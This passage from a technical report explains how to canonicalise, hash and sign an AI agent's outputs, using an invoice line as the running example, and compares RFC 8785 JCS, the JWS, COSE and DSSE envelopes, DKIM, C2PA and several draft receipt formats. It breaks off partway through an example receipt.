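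```
7b 22 61 70 70 72 6f 76 65 22 3a 74 72 75 65 2c 22
74 6f 74 61 6c 22 3a 34 2e 35 2c 22 76 65 6e 64 6f
72 22 3a 22 43 61 66 c3 a9 20 4e 6f 72 64 22 7d
```

D8 is the digest of these bytes. A receipt that contains D8 instead of D1 will match the original line, the Python version and the PostgreSQL version, because all three have the same canonical form. If somebody changes the total to 9.50, the canonical form contains 9.5 and the check correctly fails.

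The company can store the output in any of these forms. Rundgren and colleagues count this as the main advantage of canonicalising: the data stays ordinary, readable JSON, and the canonical bytes need only exist for as long as it takes to hash them. (A signer can also avoid canonicalisation altogether by preserving the original bytes.)

### Two near misses

Python programmers often try to get the same effect by telling the standard library to sort the keys and leave out the spaces. For the invoice this gives 54 bytes instead of 50:

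```
{"approve":true,"total":4.5,"vendor":"Caf\u00e9 Nord"}
```

By default, Python's serialiser replaces every character outside ASCII with an escape, so é takes six bytes instead of two. *Actions with Receipts* serialises its events with sorted keys, compact separators and this ASCII escaping. That works as long as every verifier does the same, but one using a JCS library will compute different bytes whenever an event contains an accented letter. Chueayen forbids such escapes and observes that mainstream serialisers differ by default on whether to use them.

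Turning off the escaping gives exactly the 50 bytes above, but it doesn't fully implement JCS. Python reads the correct total of 45.00 as a floating-point number and writes 45.0, whereas JCS requires 45. A builder who tests only the invoice above might miss this difference.

Unicode can also represent é either as one character, U+00E9, or as a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two forms look the same on screen. Text from file names and PDFs sometimes contains the two-character form.

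| Spelling of é in the canonical line | Bytes for é | Length of the line |
|---|---|---|
| One character | C3 A9 | 50 |
| The escape \u00e9 | 5C 75 30 30 65 39 | 54 |
| e and a combining accent | 65 CC 81 | 51 |

A JCS library turns the 54-byte line into the 50-byte line, because in JSON an escape and the character it stands for are the same data. It leaves the 51-byte line unchanged. Rundgren and colleagues deliberately left Unicode normalisation, which would convert one spelling into the other, out of JCS, and they require every program in the chain to preserve strings as they are. If a database or an export tool normalises text along the way, the check will fail.

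A format's rules can specify one spelling. *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026), an individual draft and work in progress at revision 04, states that if a format has fixed a normalisation form, verifiers must reject a string that doesn't comply rather than convert it.

### Sorting names by UTF-16 code unit

Each Unicode character has a number, its *code point*. UTF-16, the encoding that JavaScript, Java and .NET use for strings in memory, stores a character in one 16-bit unit if its code point is at most U+FFFF. Characters with higher code points, including most emoji, take two units, both from the range D800 to DFFF, which Unicode reserves for such pairs. JCS sorts names by comparing their 16-bit units as numbers.

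Rundgren and colleagues provide an object with seven names to test the sorting. The correct order is carriage return, the digit 1, the control character U+0080, ö, €, a grinning-face emoji and the Hebrew letter dalet with a dot (U+FB33). The last two names are the difficult ones:

| Name | Code point | UTF-16 code units | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinning face | 1F600 | D83D DE00 | F0 9F 98 80 |
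| Dalet with dagesh | FB33 | FB33 | EF AC B3 |

The emoji U+1F600 sorts before U+FB33 in UTF-16, because its first code unit, D83D, is less than FB33. It sorts after U+FB33 by code point, because 1F600 is greater than FB33, and also by UTF-8 bytes. Python compares strings by code point, so its key-sorting option gives the wrong order here.

The orders differ only if, at the first place where two names differ, one has a character above U+FFFF and the other has one between U+E000 and U+FFFF. An emoji in a value makes no difference, and neither does an emoji in a name if all the other names are in Latin letters. With fixed ASCII names such as "vendor" and "total", all of these orders give the same result. They can differ when an agent chooses the names itself, for instance by turning the column headings of a customer's spreadsheet into JSON.

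Hopley wrongly describes JCS as sorting by code point, and an implementation that followed his description would fail the RFC's test.

### Number format, exponents and minus zero

A double stores a number with 53 significant binary digits. It can hold 4.5 exactly, but it stores 0.1 as a slightly larger value. JavaScript writes a double as the shortest decimal that parses back to the same double, so it writes this value as 0.1.

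Sometimes two equally short decimals parse to the same double. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of the double whose exact value is 1424953923781206.25. Both 1424953923781206.2 and 1424953923781206.3 parse to it, and they are equally far from it. JCS follows an additional rule in the JavaScript standard that breaks such ties by choosing the even last digit, so it writes 1424953923781206.2. A serialiser without that rule could write 1424953923781206.3, and all its numbers could still be read back correctly.

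Numbers of 10^21 or more get an exponent, as do non-zero numbers smaller than 10^-6. These samples come from the RFC:

| Number in the input | JCS output |
|---|---|
| 4.50 | 4.5 |
| 2e-3 | 0.002 |
| 333333333.33333329 | 333333333.3333333 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.000000000000000000000000001 | 1e-27 |
| 999999999999999900000 | 999999999999999900000 |
| 1E30 | 1e+30 |

Python switches to exponents at different points from RFC 8785 and pads them to two digits, so it writes 0.00001 as 1e-05. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*, a textbook chapter, gives the right thresholds but wrongly omits the plus sign from positive exponents. A library written from it would produce 1e30 instead of 1e+30, so its digest would differ from that of a correct implementation.

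Doubles have a separate minus zero, which JavaScript writes as 0, so under the RFC's original text someone could change a stored 0 to -0 without affecting the digest. Peter Patel-Schneider reported this as a technical error on 2 May 2024, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* shows it as verified on 15 May (erratum 7920). Under the correction, a parser should raise an error when it reads -0. The only other erratum as of June 2024, number 6292, is also verified and corrects a section number in a reference to the JavaScript standard.

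The correction for minus zero isn't easy to apply, because Rundgren and colleagues designed JCS to work with existing parsers unchanged, and those parsers accept -0. A builder who wants to follow the erratum must check for -0 in the parser or in the text before parsing. Some libraries may reject a file containing -0 while others compute a digest for it, and both behaviours are allowed because the erratum uses "should" rather than "must".

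### Inputs to reject

Suppose that someone edits the stored invoice line to contain two totals:

```
{"vendor": "Café Nord", "total": 4500.00, "total": 4.50, "approve": true}
```

JSON's specification doesn't define which value counts. As the security company Bishop Fox explains, a parser may take either value or report an error. The standard parsers in Python and JavaScript keep the last one. A verifier that uses either parser will read 4.50, compute the same 50 canonical bytes as before and get the digest D8. If the payment program's parser keeps the first value, the company pays 4500.00.

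JCS forbids this input, but a canonicaliser that runs after an ordinary parser can't enforce the rule, because the parser has already discarded the larger total. The verifier needs a parser that rejects repeated names, and the payment program should use one too. Rundgren and colleagues require applications to check the data against I-JSON before acting on it, and to stop if the check fails.

Half of a UTF-16 pair can also appear on its own. This *lone surrogate* isn't a character and has no valid UTF-8 encoding, so JCS libraries must stop with an error. The most likely cause is a program that cuts a string to a fixed length. For example, Farley's format has an optional 256-character preview. If a JavaScript program counts in code units and the 256th unit is the first half of an emoji, the preview ends in a lone surrogate and the runtime can't sign the receipt. Cutting the string between whole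 characters avoids the error.

Some programs replace lone surrogates with U+FFFD, the symbol for an unreadable character, instead of stopping. Nora Foundation warns that the signer and the verifier may then see different content under the same valid signature. The replacement also gives different damaged strings the same bytes, and so the same digest.

JCS libraries must also stop if the data contains NaN ("not a number") or infinity. JSON has no way to write these values, but Python's serialiser writes them by default.

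### Changes that canonicalisation hides

Canonicalisation ignores differences on purpose. It does harm if it ignores a difference that some other program takes into account.

Suppose the agent also returns a payment reference, the number 9007199254740993. This is 2^53 + 1, the smallest positive integer that a double can't represent exactly. A JavaScript parser rounds it to 9007199254740992 before the canonicaliser sees it. If someone later changes the stored reference to 9007199254740992, the canonical bytes and the digest stay the same, so the check passes. A Python or Java payment program that reads integers exactly may then send the money under another customer's reference. The editor doesn't have to search for a SHA-256 collision, because the parser makes the two references identical before they are hashed. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (2026) treats such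 failures as a recurring weakness in cryptographic systems.

The gaps between neighbouring doubles widen as the numbers grow. Just below 2^63, the limit for signed 64-bit integers, the gap is 1,024, so about a thousand references share each canonical form. The largest signed 64-bit integer, 9223372036854775807, becomes 9223372036854776000, which is too large for that type. Amounts can be affected too. In a cryptocurrency whose coins divide into 10^18 units, an amount in those units passes 2^53 at less than a hundredth of a coin.

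Strictly speaking, 9007199254740993 isn't valid input for JCS, because a double can't express it. A library that receives exact integers from its parser can refuse it, but a library in JavaScript usually can't, since the original number is gone. Rundgren and colleagues advise keeping integers between −(2^53 − 1) and 2^53 − 1 and writing larger or more precise numbers as strings:

```
{"reference":"9007199254740993"}
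```

JCS copies the contents of a string unchanged, so altering the last digit now alters the digest.

They expect money to need the same treatment, because floating-point arithmetic isn't exact for decimal amounts. A runtime that adds 1.10 and 2.20 as doubles gets 3.3000000000000003, while one that uses decimal arithmetic gets 3.3. JCS correctly treats these as different numbers, so the two runtimes produce different digests for the same invoice. Not every receipt format follows the advice. An example in Farley's draft has an amount of 99.50 as a plain number, which JCS turns into 99.5. This is harmless here because a double can hold 99.5 exactly, but implementers tend to copy examples.

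Writing the total as "4.50" makes the canonical invoice line 53 bytes long. It also allows equal amounts to produce different bytes, because "4.50" and "4.5" are different strings for the same amount, so the format has to specify the number of decimal places. Hopley recommends a string of digits in the currency's smallest unit, here "450", which has no decimal places to specify.

Strings canonicalise to the same bytes only if no program converts them beforehand. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a parser that turns the string "055" into the integer 55 and "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date object. When the program writes the data out again, the strings become "55" and "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", so canonicalising the result gives different bytes from the original. To prevent this, Rundgren and colleagues require programs to keep the original string and convert a separate copy for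 calculations.

JCS also produces different bytes for different strings that mean the same thing. The times 12:00:00Z, 12:00:00+00:00 and 13:00:00+01:00 on the same day are one instant but three strings. Hopley therefore bans time strings and requires whole milliseconds since the start of 1970. This is stricter than necessary for a stored receipt, because the verifier hashes the string as stored. But the rule is useful when two parties build the same object independently, as with Farley's optional action_ref. Two systems that assess the same action are supposed to compute the same hash from the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. If one writes the time with Z and the other with +00:00, the hashes will differ.

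An absent field and a field set to null are also different data. If the agent's schema has an optional "note", the runtime must decide whether an invoice without one gets "note":null or no "note" field. Farley requires the first receipt in a chain to omit the field that links to the previous receipt, because setting it to null or an empty string would change the signing input.

### How three drafts serialise the same data

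Farley applies JCS to the receipt's payload. Sahu has her own rules. The outer fields of her receipts come in a fixed order that isn't alphabetical, and only the names inside params are sorted. If a runtime put the digests for the invoice into one of her receipts, the signing input would be:

```
{"step_id":"s-17","action_id":"invoice.read","params":
{"input_hash":"<D3>","output_hash":"<D8>"},"success":true,
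"ts_ms":1791191520000}
```

(The line breaks are only for display.) JCS would put action_id first and step_id after params. The two versions have the same length and content, but a signature over one isn't valid for the other. If a verifier passes the signed fields to a JCS library, no receipt in Sahu's format will verify, even when the data is simple. Sahu says the fixed order follows existing practice and leaves open whether a later revision should adopt JCS throughout.

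Chueayen sorts all names and follows JCS in most respects, but has his own rule for numbers. He writes whole numbers as integers and every other number as the shortest decimal that reads back as the same double. An issuer must round a number below 10^-4 or from 10^21 upwards before signing it, because common serialisers write such numbers differently.

The drafts agree on the invoice's 4.50 but not on these inputs:

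| Input | Farley (JCS) | Sahu | Chueayen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Issuer must round first |
| 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 0.0000001 | Issuer must round first |
| 1e30 | 1e+30 | 1 and thirty zeros | Issuer must not sign it |
| 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992, or an error | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740993 |
| Names 😀 and U+FB33 | 😀 first | U+FB33 first | Order not specified |
| Line break in a string | \n | \n | \n or \u000a |
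| Repeated name | Error | No rule | Error |

The entries for 9007199254740993 follow the wording of Sahu's and Chueayen's rules, neither of which limits integers to those a double can represent exactly. In practice, the result depends on the parser. One of Sahu's four verifiers is in TypeScript, and if it uses JavaScript's built-in parser, it will round the number and reject a receipt that her compiled verifier accepts. She recommends writing amounts as integers in a small unit such as cents, which is safe only below 2^53. Her warning against fractions is sound, since implementations format them differently.

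Chueayen requires the shortest decimal for each number but gives no rule for ties, which occur with numbers such as 1424953923781206.25. His advice to round very small numbers before hashing also causes a problem for request_hash, which covers the request as the caller sent it. He specifies the rounding only for one money field, to two decimal places, so if a request contains a setting of 0.00001, a verifier who holds the original can't reproduce the hash without knowing how the issuer rounded it. The missing sort order also matters mainly for request_hash, because a request can contain any field names, while those in the receipt itself are fixed and in ASCII.

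Farley uses JCS for every JSON object he hashes, but not for every list. He sorts the leaves of his optional Merkle tree by the UTF-8 bytes of their names, and the files in a policy manifest by code point. These two orders are always the same, but in rare cases they differ from JCS order. An implementer who sorts the leaves with a JCS library's comparison function will get the wrong root for the emoji and the Hebrew letter.

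A builder can avoid nearly all of this by restricting the data. If names are in ASCII, and the values are booleans, strings and integers (no −0, and none beyond 2^53 − 1), the only differences left are Sahu's outer order, her missing rule on repeated names and Chueayen's open choice of escapes for control characters. For a new format, JCS is the better choice because it has published test data and libraries in many languages. The receipt should also name the scheme in a signed field, as Hopley does with canon_version, so that a verifier knows which rules the signer used.

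### Whether JCS libraries agree

Hopley reports the broadest comparison. On 24 May 2026, he ran 24 test objects through eight JCS libraries, one each for Python, TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java, PHP, C# and Ruby. All 192 outputs matched the expected bytes.

This is encouraging for anyone whose receipts resemble his, but it provides little evidence about the hard cases. The test objects come from his receipt format and from the hashes that identify actions in it. His rules for such data require integer timestamps and recommend strings for amounts, so the objects probably contain few numbers that are hard to format. He also published the result himself, in support of his own specification.

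He says the libraries have "non-overlapping author sets", but his table lists Samuel Erdtman, a co-author of the RFC, for both the TypeScript and the Java library. Libraries with a common origin, such as a shared author, can share a mistake. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) raises this problem for RDF, a different data format with its own canonicalisation. Three of the RDF libraries it covers descend from the same program, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent libraries would be.

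There appears to be no published count of how often JCS libraries disagree. Nora Foundation opens its chapter with three organisations whose Python, Go and JavaScript programs compute different hashes for the same record, but it gives no measurements. The chapter's list of recurring bugs is more useful: sorting by the wrong unit, misformatting numbers near the exponent thresholds, and mishandling lone surrogates, minus zero and NaN.

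A builder can test for these directly. The RFC has the sorting test and a table of doubles with their correct output, and its authors publish a larger file of numbers separately. They also suggest generating random doubles and comparing the results with V8, Google's JavaScript engine. One sample in the RFC covers most of the rules for strings. The input is:

```
"\u20ac$\u000F\u000aA'\u0042\u0022\u005c\\\"\/"
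```

A correct library writes:

```
"€$\u000f\nA'B\"\\\\\"/"
```

Canonicalisation removes the escapes from the euro sign, the B and the slash, writes the escape for the control character U+000F in lowercase (`\u000f`), and shortens the escape for the line break to `\n`.

A common shortcut is to canonicalise data, parse the result, canonicalise it again and check that nothing has changed, but as Nora Foundation points out, this can't detect a library that is consistently wrong. The home-made Python version passes because it writes 45.00 as 45.0 both times. The tests should also include inputs the library must reject, such as repeated names and lone surrogates. They should start from JSON text rather than data already in memory, because the parser can lose repeated names and large integers.

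## Keeping the exact bytes, and handling text, files and streams

A verifier who has the exact bytes the signer hashed can hash them again and compare the results, without using JCS. The hard part is keeping those bytes unchanged, because they may be sent inside a JSON message or stored in a database for years. Some signature formats therefore wrap the output so that other programs are less likely to reformat it.

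The first examples below use the 50-byte canonical invoice line, whose digest is D8. The same wrappers can hold the original 56 bytes, a PDF or any other data.

### JWS, COSE and the Dead Simple Signing Envelope

JSON Web Signature (JWS), an IETF standard from 2015, writes the payload in base64url, which represents any bytes with letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. Three bytes become four characters, so the invoice line becomes these 67:

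```
eyJhcHByb3ZlIjp0cnVlLCJ0b3RhbCI6NC41LCJ2ZW5kb3IiOiJDYWbDqSBOb3JkIn0
```

A program that re-indents the surrounding message leaves this string unchanged, because the payload's spaces and numbers are encoded. The signing input is a header in the same encoding, a full stop and the encoded payload. With the header {"alg":"Ed25519"}, the signing input is 91 bytes long. The verifier checks the signature over the characters as they arrived, then decodes them. Anyone who looks up the total in a log also has to decode the payload. Rundgren and colleagues wanted to avoid this inconvenience with JCS.

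COSE does the same job for CBOR, a binary counterpart of JSON. CBOR has a byte string type, with the length stored before the content, so COSE doesn't need base64. The invoice line appears unchanged after the two bytes 58 32, where 32 is hexadecimal for its length of 50 bytes. The signing input is a CBOR array containing a fixed label, the signed header, any extra data agreed by both sides, and the payload. If the header names only the algorithm and there is no extra data, the array is 69 bytes long. For receipts that omit the output, a draft from an IETF working group adds headers that mark the payload as a digest. A verifier can then check the signature without the content, and the headers can include hints about where to find it.

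The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) is common in software supply chains. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines its signing input as one line:

```
DSSEv1 <bytes in type> <type> <bytes in payload> <payload>
```

For the invoice, with an invented type, the line is:

```
DSSEv1 36 application/vnd.example.invoice+json 50 {"approve":true,"total":4.5,"vendor":"Café Nord"}
```

This line has 100 bytes, and the last 50 are the payload. The signer signs the line but sends a JSON envelope instead, containing the payload in base64, the type and the signature. The verifier rebuilds the line from these. Sigstore, a widely used signing project, gives the same formula in its schema file, *envelope.proto*.

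The lengths fix the boundary between type and payload, which would be ambiguous if a signer just joined the two strings. The lengths are in bytes. A program that counts characters will write 49, because é is one character, and other verifiers will reject its signatures. The test vector in *DSSE Protocol*, with the payload "hello world", is entirely ASCII, so a program with this mistake will still pass it.

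The type stops a signature made for one application from being valid in another. An expenses program might also accept an object with "approve" and "total", and treat it as permission to reimburse an employee. *DSSE Protocol* therefore advises against general types such as application/json.

| Format | Payload as carried | Signing input for the invoice | Payload type |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWS | 67 characters of base64url | 91 bytes | Optional in the signed header |
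| COSE | 50 bytes after a 2-byte prefix | 69 bytes | Optional in the signed header |
| DSSE | 68 characters of base64 | 100 bytes | Always signed |

An envelope may not protect its payload if the payload is extracted twice. If an attacker sends a DSSE envelope with two members named "payload", the verifier may check one while the payment program acts on the other. *DSSE Protocol* requires the verifier to pass on the bytes it checked and forbids extracting the payload from the envelope again.

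### Canonical signatures with exact chain links

Sahu uses both methods in one format. Her signatures cover a canonical form, so they remain valid after reformatting. But each receipt links to the previous one through prev_hash, the SHA-256 digest of the previous line exactly as the signer wrote it, without the final line break. The other chained formats she surveys hash a re-canonicalised copy. With her method, a verifier can check the chain without a canonicaliser, and two programs that write 0.0000001 differently still compute the same link.

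In return, the log has to remain a text file. If the company loads the receipts into a PostgreSQL jsonb column and exports them again, the signatures will still be valid but the links will be broken. Deleting or reordering whole receipts has the same effect, because each receipt has its own signature, and so does changing a member that Sahu leaves unsigned. An investigator who finds valid signatures and broken links therefore can't assume that reformatting is the cause. The number of broken links is a clue, because reformatting the whole log breaks every link, while deleting one receipt from the middle breaks only one. But once a program has reformatted the whole log, the investigator can no longer use the links to detect a deletion, so the company should keep the original file.

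Line breaks are a particular hazard. Unix systems end a line with the byte 0A, and Windows programs often use 0D 0A. If a file transfer converts the log to Windows line breaks, a verifier that splits it at 0A leaves a 0D at the end of each line and gets the wrong digests. A verifier that opens the file in text mode may drop both bytes and report that the chain is intact. Sahu forbids normalising lines before hashing, so verifiers should read the log as bytes.

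### Choosing between exact bytes and a canonical form

The main reason to keep the exact bytes is security. Krishna, in *in-toto*, describes moving in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, to DSSE because canonicalisation "should be avoided for security reasons". Part of the problem is the order in which the verifier works. A DSSE verifier checks the signature, then the type, and only then parses the payload. Rundgren and colleagues tell applications to parse the JSON, check its contents and verify the signature last, so the parser must handle input that an attacker may have written. A DSSE verifier must also parse the outer envelope before checking the signature, but an envelope with three members gives an attacker less to exploit than an arbitrary document does. Keeping the exact bytes also avoids the collisions that JCS allows between large integers.

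Canonicalisation leaves the signed data as ordinary JSON, but XML signatures also relied on canonicalisation and often failed to validate. Rundgren and colleagues blame this mostly on differing interpretations of XML's intricate rules. They argue that JCS should do better because JSON has no namespaces or default values and because I-JSON excludes troublesome data. The comparison with XML is fair, but JCS still needs every implementation to produce the same canonical form, and keeping the exact bytes avoids that requirement.

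For stored files, keeping the exact bytes is better than canonicalising. A file system returns the bytes a program wrote, and a PDF or spreadsheet may have no canonical form.

For API messages, an envelope is safer if both ends were built to check signatures, but a canonical form is more convenient if many clients want plain JSON and only some check the signature. Trusted Shops chose JCS with a plain Ed25519 signature for its API responses because JWS would have required another library and more specification for a response that was already the payload (*Raw Ed25519 signature*). It also rejected sending the signature in an HTTP header, since a cached or forwarded response would lose it. *JWS Clear Text JSON Signature Option (JWS/CT)* (Jordan, 2022) describes a compromise that leaves the payload out of the JWS and computes the signature over the payload's JCS form, although that draft was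 due to expire in December 2022.

Records that people edit need a canonical form, so that the check still passes when only the formatting has changed. An accountant may open an invoice in a web form and press Save without changing anything, and the program behind the form may rewrite the whole line with different bytes. If he changes the amount, the check should fail, and the company needs a new receipt for the new version.

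Some companies keep the exact bytes in one database column and a parsed copy in another for searching. The signature check covers only the exact bytes. If a payment program reads the amount from the parsed copy, someone could change 4.50 to 9.50 there without the check detecting it. The program should instead parse the bytes that the verifier has checked.

A builder can also combine the two methods by canonicalising the output once, at capture, and then storing and signing the resulting 50 bytes. JCS output is valid JSON, so other programs can read it directly. A verifier normally hashes the stored bytes, but if only a reformatted copy survives, the verifier can canonicalise it and still get D8. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), an individual draft and work in progress at revision 01, describes a similar approach. Its receipts have a canonical JSON payload, which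 the issuer can send with its own signature or place in a COSE envelope. JCS does sort the fields into a less natural order and discard the original spelling of 4.50, so the runtime should also keep the original if it matters exactly what the model wrote.

### Line endings, spaces and accents in plain text

Suppose that the agent returns a note instead of JSON:

```
Café Nord
Total: 4.50
```

With the byte 0A after each line, the note has 23 bytes and the digest D9. Several common changes leave it looking the same on the screen:

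| Change | Typical cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23 bytes |
| 0D 0A after each line | Git on Windows | 25 bytes |
| No final line break | A shell script | 22 bytes |
| A space after 4.50 | Copying from a table | 24 bytes |
| Byte-order mark (EF BB BF) at the start | Spreadsheet export | 26 bytes |
| é as e and a combining accent | Text from a PDF | 24 bytes |

Each of these changes produces a different digest. In JFrog's *Deploy Evidence Directly Using Your Own DSSE*, a script removes the final line break from a file before it builds the envelope. If a text editor has saved the canonical invoice line with a line break at the end, the file on disk has 51 bytes and the signed payload has 50. A verifier who doesn't know about the script will hash all 51 bytes and get a digest that doesn't match the signed one.

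Plain text has no equivalent of JCS, because it has no grammar that separates data from layout. In Markdown, for example, two spaces at the end of a line force a line break, so removing trailing spaces changes how the text is displayed.

Email offers the longest experience with this problem. Mail servers sign messages under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), standardised in RFC 6376. The sending server hashes the message body, puts the digest in a header field and signs that field together with others such as the sender's address. Before hashing, the server puts the body into one of two canonical forms:

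- **Simple.** Remove empty lines at the end of the body and make sure that it ends with one line break.
- **Relaxed.** Also remove spaces and tabs at the end of each line, and replace every other run of them with a single space.

Suppose that the agent mails its note with some stray spacing. In this display a dot is a space and ↵ is the pair 0D 0A, which mail uses for every line break:

```
Café·Nord↵
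Total:···4.50·↵
↵
↵
```

These are 32 bytes. The simple form drops the two empty lines, leaving 28 bytes. The relaxed form also removes the space after 4.50 and two of the three spaces before it, leaving 25 bytes, the same as the tidy note with Windows line breaks. A mail system that trims a trailing space breaks a signature over the simple form but not one over the relaxed form.

The relaxed form is risky for text in which spacing has a meaning. If the agent returns this Python program, moving the last line four spaces to the left makes it pay every invoice, approved or not:

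```
for invoice in invoices:
    if approved(invoice):
        log(invoice)
        pay(invoice)
```

The relaxed form replaces the eight spaces before "pay" with one. It does the same with four spaces, so both programs have the same digest. RFC 6376 recommends the simple form to anyone worried about messages hidden in the spacing. (A separate option, which signs only the beginning of the body, has its own dangers.)

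Neither form protects against a change of encoding. An old mail relay may rewrite é as =C3=A9, which invalidates the signature under either form, so RFC 6376 advises senders to convert such characters before signing. Likewise, an agent's runtime should make any change it can foresee to an output before it computes the digest.

DKIM also doesn't convert between the two spellings of é. Converting the text to Unicode's normalisation form NFC, which uses the single character, would make the 24-byte and 23-byte notes equal. Signer and verifier must agree whether to apply it. Toraman leaves the choice to each deployment and warns that a verifier's setting can change the verdict in either direction for strings that aren't in NFC. Two honest verifiers can therefore disagree about the same receipt. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces characters such as ² with plain equivalents. It would turn "10²"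 into "102", so it shouldn't be used for a digest that has to protect amounts.

For text that only passes between programs, hashing the bytes and storing them as a file is best. If people will copy the text into other documents, the receipt format should specify UTF-8 without a byte-order mark, one kind of line break and NFC, and leave all other spacing unchanged.

### Images and documents that contain their own signature

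A scanned invoice or PDF report can have a separate receipt, like any other file, but many publishers prefer to put the signed record inside the file so that the two stay together. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main specification for embedding these records, which it calls manifests.

The manifest contains a digest of the file, so embedding it in the file changes the digest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026) solves this by leaving the manifest out of the hash. For example, if a finished PDF of 212,000 bytes has a 12,000-byte manifest after the first 150,000 bytes, the signer hashes those 150,000 bytes and the last 50,000, and records the skipped range in the manifest. The manifest's own signature protects it. The verifier should check that the skipped range contains only the manifest, since anyone could change other data there without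 affecting the hash.

C2PA calls this digest a *hard binding* and allows only one per manifest. For formats made of labelled blocks, such as JPEG and PNG, it recommends listing the blocks with their digests instead of using byte positions. It also recommends that the digest cover metadata such as where a photograph was taken. This protects the metadata from later changes, but the signer doesn't thereby vouch for its accuracy. To vouch for the location, the signer must repeat it in a signed statement of their own.

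A hard binding fails when software re-encodes the file. If an employee sends the scanned invoice through a messaging app that compresses images, the copy may look identical although most of its bytes have changed. C2PA handles such copies with *soft bindings*, which are either invisible watermarks or fingerprints computed from the picture itself. A simple fingerprint shrinks the image to a grid of eight by eight cells and records whether each cell is brighter than the average. Compression rarely changes many of these 64 bits, so a program can use the fingerprint to search a database for the original and its manifest.

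This shows that two pictures look alike, not that they match exactly. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, so each cell in the 8-by-8 grid covers about 310 by 438 pixels. The decimal point in 4.50 is only a few pixels wide, so someone could move it to make 45.0 without changing any of the 64 bits. C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard one.

Plain text has nowhere obvious to put a manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification encodes it as a run of invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, and hashes the text while skipping the range that holds the manifest, as in other files. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, lists three methods in version 2.4: invisible characters for unstructured text, a visible block in a comment or at the top of a structured file,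 and dedicated elements for HTML.

The hashing rules differ between these methods. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for the invisible method, the signer removes the manifest from unstructured text and converts the rest to NFC before hashing, because copying and pasting can change the code points that represent accented characters. For structured text such as source code, the signer hashes the raw bytes without normalising them. According to the library, the specification reserves the invisible method for cases where nothing else is feasible.

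An agent's runtime may issue its receipt before another program embeds such a manifest in the file. The verifier would then hash a file with thousands of extra bytes, and the result wouldn't match the digest in the receipt, even if a reader saw no difference. To avoid this, either the runtime must issue the receipt last or the company must keep the file as it was before embedding.

### Hashing a stream and recording where it stopped

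Language models usually send their output piece by piece, and a runtime can hash each piece as it arrives. SHA-256 allows this because it processes its input in 64-byte blocks and keeps a state of only 32 bytes between them. The digest doesn't depend on how the output is split into pieces.

The runtime must hash the pieces as bytes. In the invoice line as the agent first wrote it, é occupies bytes 16 and 17, and a piece may end between them. A program that decodes each piece separately may replace each half with U+FFFD. Each U+FFFD takes three bytes, so the program would hash 60 bytes instead of 56. The runtime should also leave out of the hash the event names and other wrapping that an API adds to each piece, because these aren't part of the answer.

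Streaming works well for D1, the digest of the exact bytes, but not for D8. JCS puts the "approve" field first, but the agent sends it last, so the canonicaliser has to wait for the whole answer.

Signing is also easier with a digest. Ed25519 reads its message twice when signing, so signing the output directly means storing all of it first. If the runtime instead signs a short receipt that contains the digest, it only has to store the receipt. *Mesh* (2024), an Internet-Draft and work in progress, supports this by dividing an envelope into a header, a payload and a trailer. The header has everything the reader needs to start processing, and the digest and signature can come after the payload, in the trailer. A later draft of the same format, *Data At Rest Envelope* (2025), adds a binary version that avoids the overhead of base64 by putting a length in front of each part.

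When the signature is sent in a trailer, the recipient sees the output before they can verify it. This is fine for a person watching text appear on a screen, but a payment program should not act on the output until it has received and verified the signature.

The end of the stream needs a signed mark of its own, because a shortened text can look complete. If the agent is sending "Total: 4500.00" and the connection breaks after nine bytes, the recipient has "Total: 45". The runtime can compute a valid digest of those nine bytes, and without further information a receipt containing it would look like a receipt for a finished answer. It should therefore state the length and whether the model finished. If the invoice line broke off after 40 of its 56 bytes, the signed fields might be:

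```
{
  "output_hash": "sha256:<D10>",
  "output_bytes": 40,
  "status": "interrupted"
}
```

D10 is the digest of the first 40 bytes, which end just after the total and before "approve". An auditor can confirm that by then the agent had reported 4.50 but hadn't yet approved anything. A separate status for answers cut off by a length limit is useful, since the model stopped early but the connection didn't fail.

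Where the break occurred also matters. If the model finished but the client's connection failed, the runtime has 56 bytes and the client may have 40. The runtime's receipt for D1 is correct, but the client can't check his partial copy against it. If the runtime itself crashes, it writes no trailer, so there is no receipt.

Long outputs can avoid both problems if the runtime signs them in segments, for example one receipt per page, and links each receipt to the one before it. C2PA likewise has separate segment-by-segment methods for live video. If the connection drops, the client can still verify every segment he received in full. But a chain with its last segments missing still looks intact, as Sahu warns about logs. The remedy she describes for logs is a signed statement with the chain's identity, the number of records and the digest of the last one. At the end of a stream, a statement like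 this lets the client confirm that he has everything. Until it arrives, he should treat the output as incomplete.

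## Signing the digest and running the check

Once the output's bytes are fixed, the runtime can hash them and sign a receipt. A verifier can later hash a stored copy the same way and check it against the receipt. The signer and verifier must agree on every byte they hash or sign, and the drafts for agent receipts have not always made that possible.

### From the invoice line to a stored receipt

1. **Capture the output.** The runtime reads the 56 bytes that the model returned.
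2. **Fix the bytes.** Other programs will rewrite the invoice line, so the runtime parses it, rejecting repeated names, and applies JCS. This gives 50 bytes. It would leave a PDF or a text file as it is.
3. **Hash them.** SHA-256 of the 50 bytes is D8.
4. **Build the payload of the receipt.** It contains D8, the digest of the request (D3), and the names of the hash function and the canonicalisation rule.
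5. **Form the signing input.** The runtime applies JCS again, this time to the payload.
6. **Sign.** Ed25519 produces a signature of 64 bytes, or 128 hexadecimal characters.
7. **Store the output and the receipt** where a verifier can find both.

In the format that Farley recommends for new programs, the receipt could look like this:

```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "example:invoice-output",
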